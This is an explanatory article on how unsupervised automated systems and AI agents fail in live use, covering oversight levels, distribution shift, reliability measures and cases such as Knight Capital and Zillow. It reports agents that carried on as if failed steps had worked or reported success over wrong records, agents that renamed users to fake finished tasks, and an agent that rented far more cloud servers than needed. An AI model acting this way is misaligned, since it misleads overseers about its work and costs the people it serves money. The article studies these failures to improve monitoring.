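# Operational failures of AI systems that run without oversight: wrong business decisions, financial losses, security exposures and the monitoring that catches them

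## What does it mean for an algorithm to run unsupervised?

An algorithm or AI system runs unsupervised when no person checks its actions in time to prevent or reverse harm. Software is commonly run this way. Banks let programs block card payments, retailers let them set prices, and a growing number of companies let AI systems answer customers, issue credits and change other software. People write the rules or choose the model beforehand, and someone may read a report later, but each action takes effect before anyone checks it.

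Organisations let algorithms run unsupervised mostly for practical reasons. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that continuous human oversight of every automated workflow becomes impractical at scale. It also describes how Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with an AI system in 45 days and cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. In exchange for such savings, an organisation gives up some of its chances to stop a wrong action before it does harm.

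An algorithm runs unsupervised when nobody watches it work. This is unrelated to unsupervised learning, a way of training a model in which the training procedure finds structure in unlabeled data, such as groups of customers with similar habits. In supervised learning, each training example carries a correct answer, such as "fraud" or "not fraud". Both terms describe how developers trained a model, so a model of either kind can run with or without supervision. A fraud model trained with supervised learning runs unsupervised if it blocks payments all night with nobody watching, while a customer-grouping model trained without labels runs under supervision if an analyst reads every grouping before the marketing department acts on it.

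### Three kinds of system

An online shop could automate decisions about which customers get refunds, using fixed-rule software, a predictive model or an AI agent.

Fixed-rule software follows conditions that a programmer wrote. For example, it might pay a refund whenever the item came back within 30 days and cost less than $100. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* compares a traditional rules engine to a checklist. The same input always gives the same output, so failures usually come from a bad rule, bad data, or a change to the program.

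A predictive model outputs a score, forecast or class, and a business process acts on it. The shop could train one on past claims to estimate the probability that a new claim is fraudulent, and pay the claim automatically whenever the estimate falls below 20%. People chose the threshold and the payment code that release the money, but the model learned from past claims how to score a new one, so an engineer cannot find a mistake in the scoring by reading through rules.

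An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, and is usually built on a language model. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. The shop's agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, check the returns policy, ask for a photograph of the damage and then issue the refund.

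Supervising an agent differs a good deal from supervising a predictive model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing a prediction or a risk score meant checking whether one output was correct. An agent takes a long series of intermediate actions, often faster than a person can read them, and a wrong refund at the end may result from a mistaken order lookup several steps earlier.

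Most business agents combine deterministic rules with some freedom of decision, according to IMDA. The shop's agent, for example, could check a fraud score before every payment and have a fixed limit on the amount, so a single refund would involve all three kinds of system. OpenAI does not count simple chatbots or programs that classify the mood of a message as agents, because the language model in them does not control the sequence of work.

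### The parts of an agent

OpenAI divides an agent into three components (model, tools and instructions), while Anthropic divides it into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Five parts are useful for tracing a failure to its source: the model, instructions, tools, credentials and memory.

The model is the language model that generates the agent's next step from the current situation. The instructions are text the company writes for the model, such as the returns policy and a statement of what the agent may not do. A prohibition in the instructions cannot itself block an action, because it is only more text for the model to process. IMDA therefore advises companies to put safeguards for higher-risk actions in the surrounding software, which can block an action whatever the model outputs.

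Tools are the functions an agent uses to affect anything outside itself, and each use of one is a tool call. Order lookups and refunds are both tool calls. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read an expense receipt without tools but cannot file it.

Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program act on another system, so they determine what a tool call can affect. If the shop's policy sets a $100 limit but the agent holds a payment key that works for any amount, the agent can still pay out more than $100. Engineers call the remedy least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. A payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's collection of cases, works this way. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer.

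Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions. It lets the shop's agent recall that a customer already sent a photograph. It can also carry a mistaken fact, or one customer's private details, into later work.

### Four degrees of oversight

Engineers have used scales for decades to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

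These scales describe how much human involvement a design requires. For failures, the timing of that involvement matters more. A person may see an action before it happens, while it happens, some time afterwards, or never.

When a person must approve each action, the software waits for a decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a setup for developers in which the model can select an action, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects the tool call. A clerk at the shop sees the claim, the order and the proposed amount, and no money leaves until she agrees. She can prevent every wrong refund if she reads what she approves, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people keep doing so after many requests. Companies often require approval for only a few actions. OpenAI lists large refunds among those that should trigger human oversight, at least until confidence in the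 agent grows. A shop that requires approval only above $500 supervises its large refunds but leaves the small ones unsupervised, and those may add up to far more money.

Under live watching, the system issues refunds without the clerk's approval, but she follows them on a screen and can halt the system. She can't prevent the first wrong refund, and how many more go out before she stops the system depends on how quickly she notices and how fast it pays. At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user's only means of control are activity logs and an emergency off-switch. That amounts to live watching only if somebody is actually watching, which the design cannot guarantee.

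Some evidence suggests that as people gain experience with an agent, they shift from approving each action to watching it work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible for the users who interrupted, but the figures don't measure what the others were doing while the agent worked.

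In review afterwards, a member of staff reads the agent's refunds the next morning. She can correct the rule or switch the agent off to prevent further losses, but the money already refunded may be hard to recover. Stripe, a large payment company, gives merchants only a very short time to cancel a refund from its dashboard, according to its help page *Canceling a refund*. Checkout.com, another payment company, doesn't let merchants cancel refunds at all, according to *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* It may be able to reverse a refund once it clears. If it can't, the merchant can charge the customer's card again after warning the customer, so a reviewer who finds two hundred wrong refunds may have to write to every customer affected.

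Without oversight, nobody at the shop checks what the system is doing. A failure continues until something outside the system draws attention to it, such as an empty account, an accountant who notices a discrepancy, or a customer who reports an error in their own favor. By then, weeks may have passed, and the shop can only prevent further damage and undo whatever can still be undone.

The words "in time" in the definition of unsupervised operation matter most when review happens afterwards, because such a review can count as supervision for some actions and not for others. At Dayos, about 60% of IT tickets, including password resets and access requests, go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. The company defends this by saying that every action in the group is reversible, which is a good argument for password resets but a less convincing one for access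 requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then the user may have read files they should not have seen. A biweekly audit would come far too late for the shop's refunds, so the shop would be running unsupervised even though a person reviews its records.

### Operational failure, detection delay, reach and reversibility

An operational failure occurs when a system in live use harms the organisation or somebody else by taking a wrong action or omitting a necessary one. For agents, IMDA lists erroneous actions, actions beyond the agent's authority, unfair actions, data breaches and disruption of connected systems. A system can fail without a technical fault or an attacker, as when a refund program correctly executes a badly written rule.

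Detection delay is the time between the first wrong action in a failure and the moment someone or something notices the failure. That first action may come long before any visible damage.

Reach is how many systems, records, customers or dollars one failure can affect. Engineers often call it the "blast radius". An agent's tools and credentials largely determine its reach. For example, an agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, whatever the model outputs.

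Reversibility is the extent to which the organisation can restore the earlier state. It depends on both the action and its consequences. IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can simply reschedule, with an email to an outside party. It also notes that a change becomes hard to undo once it creates an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

Some invented figures show how these quantities combine. Say the shop pays 40 refunds an hour around the clock, and a faulty update makes each one $50 too large. The shop loses $2,000 an hour. A clerk who notices after 15 minutes has let 10 bad refunds through, at a cost of $500. A reviewer who arrives after 12 hours finds 480 of them, worth $24,000. If the error surfaces only when the accountants look 30 days later, the overpayment has reached $1.44 million. For a steady failure of this sort,

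loss = wrong actions per hour × cost of each × hours until someone stops it − whatever the shop recovers.

A ceiling on total daily refunds would limit the reach and so cap the loss for each day, even if nobody noticed anything.

The formula does not hold when one action does all the damage. If an agent deletes a customer database with a single command, a quick alarm saves little unless a backup survives. Faster detection limits harm that accumulates, but protection against a sudden, irreversible action has to be in place beforehand, as a required approval or a software block.

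Irreversible actions seem to make up a small share of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The company acknowledges that the estimates cover only one provider, that software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, and that Claude classified the calls with a limited view of the systems around them. If the 0.8% estimate is right, the sample still includes about 8,000 irreversible actions, and the percentage doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

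### Why the deployment decides

The four degrees of oversight describe how a model is used, not the model itself. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools, computer and request at all five of their levels. At the lowest level it suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at the highest it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

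They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent's tools widen or narrow that capacity. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background has much autonomy and little agency, while one with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user has much agency and little autonomy. The dangerous combination for an organisation is broad tools with nobody checking. A company can create it without changing the model, by giving the agent a new credential or switching off a confirmation box.

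Two shops can therefore buy the same model and run very different risks, for example if a clerk approves each refund in one while the agent in the other holds an unrestricted payment key and works through the weekend. Testing the model alone would give both shops the same score. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude from 695 reported incidents that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the system is configured. Oversight can also vary within a company. The Dayos agent can reset passwords without an engineer, but it needs an engineer's approval to correct a faulty connection between two business systems and may not change security settings.

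Human oversight also tends to decrease as tasks get more complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

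## Why does a system that passed its tests behave unpredictably in use?

A company that lets a system run unsupervised relies on earlier tests, which show how the system handled particular cases under particular conditions, often only once each. After launch, the cases and conditions change, and an AI agent may handle even the same case differently the second time. Predictive models and agents can fail in more ways than fixed-rule software, which mostly behaves unpredictably when it receives inputs the programmer did not expect.

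### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers built and tested it on. In a lender's model of default risk, for example, x is an applicant's details (income, debts, payment history) and y is the outcome (default or repayment). P(x) is the mix of applicants, P(y) is the overall default rate, and P(y|x), which the model estimates, is the chance that an applicant with particular details will default.

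In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the lender trained its model on salaried employees over 30 and then starts advertising to students. Applicants with the same details are as risky as before, but the model estimates risk well only where it had plenty of examples. Its score for a 20-year-old with no credit history may be little better than a guess, yet it looks as precise as any other score, and the payment software treats it the same way.

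In label shift, P(y) changes, but defaulters still have the same kinds of details as past defaulters, and the same goes for people who repay. Say 4% of borrowers defaulted when the lender built the model and 8% do now. Every applicant's risk has gone up, and Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds of default = old odds × (odds at 8% ÷ odds at 4%).

An applicant with a score of 5% now has a real risk of about 10%. A lender that approves everyone below 6% would therefore approve many applicants whose real risk is above that limit. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, so rescaling its scores would correct them.

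In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same borrower details no longer imply the same risk. If interest rates rise sharply, borrowers with large variable-rate mortgages face higher payments, while those with fixed rates don't. A variable-rate borrower with a spotless record may become riskier than a fixed-rate borrower with a few late payments. Rescaling the model's scores doesn't help because the ranking is wrong. The lender can see new kinds of applicant on the day they apply, but it needs new loan outcomes to detect a change in P(y|x) and retrain the model, and loans take months to go bad.

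Real events usually fit more than one category. A recession, for example, raises the overall default rate, changes who applies for loans and changes which applicant details predict default.

### Broken data feeds

Sometimes the data change even though the world has not. Suppose the lender buys data on each applicant's outstanding debts from a credit bureau, and one night the connection fails. If the lender's software fills the gap with a zero, every applicant appears to have no debts. Zero is a valid amount, so the software doesn't crash or show an error message. The model gives these applicants low risk scores, as it should for people without debts, and the lender approves their loans until someone asks why the approval rate has jumped.

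A change of units causes similar damage. If a supplier switches an income field from yearly to monthly figures, an applicant who earns $48,000 a year appears to earn $4,000. Developers seldom catch such weaknesses before launch because they usually test on a stored, cleaned copy of the data instead of the live connection.

### Feedback loops

A model can also alter the data that its developers later use to check and retrain it. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose restaurant workers defaulted at a rate of 12% during one bad year, and the model learned to refuse them. Two years later only 4% would default, but the lender has no recent loans to restaurant workers that would show the change, so the model keeps refusing them each time it is retrained.

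The lender's own performance figures would not show the mistake. They cover only approved loans, most of which borrowers repay, and omit the good customers the lender turned away.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If the lender charges 25% interest to applicants with high risk scores, the higher payments cause some to default who would have repaid the loan at 10%. Those defaults enter the next training set and make the scores look correct.

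### Underspecification

Two models can pass a test with the same score and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back test data but rely on different patterns.

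In the lender's records, for example, income and postcode might be so closely correlated that a model relying on postcode predicts defaults as well as one relying on income. The test then gives no reason to prefer either model. If a poor district later becomes fashionable and rents rise, its postcode no longer indicates low income, and only the model relying on postcode becomes less accurate.

D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting values. The models in a group scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as one using eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. A company that retrains its model every month with the same code may therefore get a model with different weaknesses each time, even if its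 test score barely changes.

### Varying output on identical input

A predictive model usually gives the same application the same score, but an agent given the same task twice may take different actions. Its language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one.

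A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) attributes this variation to the hardware and the way servers share work. Computers round intermediate results, so a long sum can come out slightly differently depending on the order of the additions, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks. In an agent, that word may determine the next tool call, and every later step follows from the result.

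When Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in different orders. This can be harmless, but it can also mean that an agent checks a customer's identity before issuing a refund in one run and after issuing it in the next.

### Incomplete instructions

People leave out details when they ask for help. A customer who writes "I want my money back for the shoes" may have bought two pairs, and may not mention that she has worn them. An agent has to ask for the missing details, look them up or guess.

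*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 507 business tasks, including refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software. A simulated customer or employee starts with a fixed request and gives more information only if the agent asks for it. Depending on the task, the agent may need to ask a question, refuse or request confirmation. The test then checks the company's simulated records for missing, wrong or extra changes, so a polite and plausible reply gets no credit if the agent refunded the wrong order.

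An agent may also need facts from places the request doesn't mention. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking bills. The median request has 43 words, while the median workspace has 188 files, some of them out of date. In one task, a saved listing shows a restaurant as open, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event that evening. Agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts. They did much worse on a task about bills, where they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

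The wording of a task can also affect how accurately a system performs it. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Most leading models lost little accuracy in simulated customer service, but several lost a good deal on open-ended research tasks. This is probably because a customer-service system has only a few valid actions, so it often takes the right one even after a slight misreading. On the open web, the same misreading can start a different search and produce a different answer.

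### Improvised repair when a step fails

Ordinary software usually stops when a step fails, unless a programmer wrote instructions for that failure, while an agent tries to continue. This is often useful, for example when a connection times out and the agent tries again. It becomes dangerous when the agent replaces the failed step with a wrong one or carries on as though the step had worked.

Li and colleagues classified failed attempts by their most visible symptom. In 79.9% of failures, averaged across 14 models, the agent did not recover from unsuccessful tool use, such as a lookup that found nothing or an action whose conditions were not met. Some agents continued as if the failed action had succeeded. The share was 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra, though this does not measure how often the model failed. In another 10.3% of failures across the 14 models, the tools worked but the agent left the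 records in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success.

Rabanser and colleagues got a more favorable result when they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well as without the faults. The two findings are compatible if the kind of failure matters. An agent can overcome a timeout by repeating the call, but to handle a refused refund or a missing order, it has to work out what is wrong.

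An agent's fix sometimes only makes the work look finished. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software company to test agents on office work. Some agents renamed users to make it look as if they had completed a task, according to *ШІ-агенти провалюють 70% офісних завдань*, a Ukrainian news report from Mezha.Media.

### How errors add up over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks without an error, it would need about 99.99% reliability per step.

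Inc. Russia reported in 2025 that research by Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for testing AI, put an agent's chance of failing within 100 steps at 63%. A 1% error rate per step gives the same figure if the steps are independent, so the 63% appears to be a calculation and shouldn't be treated as a measurement of real agents.

The steps in a real task are not independent, partly because agents recover from some errors. A programming agent may write a faulty line, see a test fail and correct it. If an agent corrects nine out of ten mistakes before they matter, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery works best where mistakes show up quickly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that they do in software, but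 that long-range planning has no known right answer to check against and early errors compound over every later step.

Agents also build on their errors. If an agent selects the wrong customer at step 3, it may carry out the next 97 steps correctly, but on the wrong account. Errors then come in clusters, which affects how many tasks fail. Across 100 tasks of 100 steps each, 100 independent errors would spoil about 63 tasks. In clusters of ten, the same number of errors would spoil only 10 tasks, with ten errors in each. The simple formula assumes that errors are independent, so it can overestimate how many tasks fail and underestimate the damage in each failed task.

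In tests, AI models do fail more often on longer tasks. Mezha.Media reported that in a test by the software company Salesforce, the best models of 2025 completed 58% of simple customer-service and sales tasks but 35% of multi-step ones. Such figures can't confirm the formula, because multi-step tasks usually have harder steps as well as more steps.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a shop tests two refund agents, and each handles 80% of test cases correctly. Agent A always succeeds on 80 of 100 types of request and always fails on the other 20. Agent B succeeds on every type 80% of the time, at random. The shop can use agent A by sending those 20 types to a clerk, but it can't tell which of agent B's refunds need one.

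Researchers measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For example, agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task. For k = 1, pass^k equals ordinary accuracy, so both agents score 80%. For k = 8, agent A still scores 80%, but agent B drops to 17% (0.8⁸). The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Developers who retry until a demonstration works are in effect looking at pass@k.

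To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible selections of eight runs contains no failures, so the estimate is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to estimate that chance precisely. An agent known to succeed 80% of the time on independent attempts would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time.

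According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), pass^k can be calculated from average accuracy only if attempts are independent, which they often are not. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business research and asked ten times, in identical words, whether the research supported each one. In 2025, the model (GPT-5 mini) answered correctly 80% of the time and gave ten correct answers for 72.9% of the hypotheses, as The Brighter Side of News reported in *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. If its errors had been independent, it would have given ten correct answers for only 11%. Most of its errors were therefore concentrated in particular hypotheses, which it often got wrong consistently. It identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so asking again and taking the majority answer would have corrected few of its mistakes.

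Tasks with tools and several steps show wider gaps:

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Average success | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research hypotheses (The Brighter Side of News) | GPT-5 mini | 10 | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| Retail customer service, 2024 (*Beyond pass@1* (2026)) | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 25% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
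| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The rows come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so only the three business-task results are directly comparable. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5's average success rate is nine percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but the share of tasks it completes on every attempt is thirty points higher. A company that compared only the averages might reasonably choose Kimi-K3 because it is cheaper, and get a much less dependable model. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but succeeded every time on only about one task in nine.

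*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs or never, because a low pass^k does not show what kind of failures the agent has. Even a brief test should reveal the tasks it never solves. Tasks it solves only sometimes are more dangerous when the agent runs unsupervised, because a single successful test can make them look safe.

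### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Newer models probably still behave unpredictably, although reliability has improved. In the most direct comparison, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but the team dropped 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. The team also tried rewording requests, making tools fail and changing data formats. They then calculated a reliability score that combines how consistent an agent was, how well it coped with these changes, and how well its stated confidence matched its success.

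Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the research tasks. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

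Part of this contrast comes from the way the team defines consistency. For each task the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. At four successes out of five the score is 0.36, and at an even split it is 0. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent. The tracker's least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than several agents with three or four times its accuracy. The definition is sensible for a company that wants to know what it will get, but it makes progress look slower than pass^k would, since pass^k gives no credit for dependable failure. (The preprint of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are out of date.)

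The business tasks of Li and colleagues give clearer evidence of improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts, so it can have succeeded 20 times in a row on at most 32.1% of tasks. The later Claude Opus 5 did so on 47.5%, an improvement of at least 15 percentage points, but it still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks. Performance in one business was also a poor guide to performance in another, since Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8.3% at car insurance tasks.

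Newer models are also unreliable on everyday tasks. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models through 53,100 attempts in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and uses tools. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. According to UA.News, it passed all three attempts at the same task in fewer than half of cases. An attempt failed if it missed a single criterion. In the restaurant task, 331 of the 531 attempts failed only because the agent did not name all the files it had relied on, so some of the measured unreliability comes from omissions that many users would forgive. For certain models, results also depended on the harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of attempts in one and 38.1% in another, so a company's tests in one harness may not predict how a model will perform in another.

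Google's results on simple questions are more encouraging. Its Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model can answer 544 elementary text and image questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress over six months. But Google sells some of these models, and answering a question is much easier than changing a customer's records over several steps. The result does suggest that models become more consistent when developers measure consistency. This fits the view of Rabanser and colleagues that reliability needs separate work and will not simply follow from higher accuracy.

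## How does a wrong automated decision become a large loss?

Most wrong automated decisions cost little. An overpaid refund or a needless software call may cost a few dollars, but the loss becomes large when a system repeats the mistake very quickly or for a very long time. As with the shop's refunds, the total depends on the rate of wrong actions, the loss on each and the time until someone stops the system. A fast trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars at about a hundred dollars per trade, and a business that buys houses can lose as much by overpaying for a few thousand of them over several months.

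### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold huge numbers of shares that no customer had ordered, and the company lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

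The program, called SMARS, followed fixed rules. It split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. It might fill an order for 1,000 shares with ten child orders of 100 shares each. Such a program has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops at 1,000.

SMARS contained an old feature called Power Peg that once had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would have sent child orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on.

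In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. The 212 parent orders that reached Power Peg led to more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order.

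Over 45 minutes, that comes to roughly 89,000 trades a minute at an average loss of $115, or about $10 million a minute. The average is a little misleading, because the loss came from getting out of the positions Knight had built up by the end of the 45 minutes. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. The loss was about 7% of the combined size of these positions.

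Knight's own trades probably made the loss worse. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Heavy buying pushes up a stock's price, so the buyer tends to pay too much and then sell after the price has fallen back. Stopping the program kept the positions from growing, but Knight still had to sell what it had bought.

Knight had a chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 a.m., pre-market orders triggered internal emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", and staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

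Almost as soon as the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell which program was responsible. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they exceeded the limit within about a second, but no software was set to block orders when that happened.

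The staff then made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused further orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to the previous version is a reasonable first response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained the fault. Knight also had no clear guidance on when its technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

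Knight spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem and attempting a repair that failed. An instruction to disconnect first and investigate later could have saved most of the money. A quicker alarm after 9:30 would have saved little, because people were already looking at the problem. At $10 million a minute, even a short discussion was expensive. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, which equals the loss from a little over one minute of the failure.

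Less than a year earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a smaller accident, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to produce price quotes. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, according to the SEC.

### Two AI agents that kept spending

An AI agent can cause a loss just by calling tools, because many of those calls cost money. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A company's accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

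*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells how an agent ran up charges while resolving ledger discrepancies for a financial-services provider. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it used on the record failed. A few attempts would have cost very little, but the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or passing it to a person. It made at least 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 each.

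Knight's program and the accounting agent both lacked a mechanism to make them stop. Programmers had accidentally disconnected a working counter in Knight's program, and the agent apparently never had a limit on how often it could retry a failed step.

A second agent spent more slowly, but its operator took much longer to notice. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how someone gave an agent full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. The agent had a deadline to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. It rented five large servers and extra services, then repeatedly reran its setup file and created more copies of everything. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

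The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a credit card. That is about $4.50 a minute over 24 hours, so someone who noticed within an hour and stopped the agent could have limited the loss to a few hundred dollars. But AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and AWS's budget alerts rely on the same data, so an operator who watched the spending figures all day might have seen nothing unusual. AWS logs new server rentals within minutes, as InfoQ points out, so the evidence was in the activity records long before it appeared in the bill.

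A delay this long is much more dangerous with a faster agent. If the accounting agent had continued at its rate of about $50,000 an hour, it would have spent about $1.2 million in 24 hours.

### Zillow Offers: a loss that built up over months

Zillow, an American property website, used to buy houses, renovate them and resell them through a business called Zillow Offers. To make a profit, it had to predict what each house would sell for after renovation. A Zillow spokesman told CNN Business that the company used its public price estimate only as a starting point, and that the difficult part was forecasting prices three to six months ahead.

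A forecast of a house's price can be wrong for months before anyone can prove it, because the real price is known only when the house sells. A trading firm, by contrast, can see its positions change every second. If Zillow paid too much for a house in May and sold it in September, it found out only in September. By then it had spent four months buying other houses with the help of similar forecasts.

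In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing Zillow Offers, its home-buying business. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes between July and September for more than it now expected to sell them for. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in those three months. The company planned to cut its workforce by about a quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

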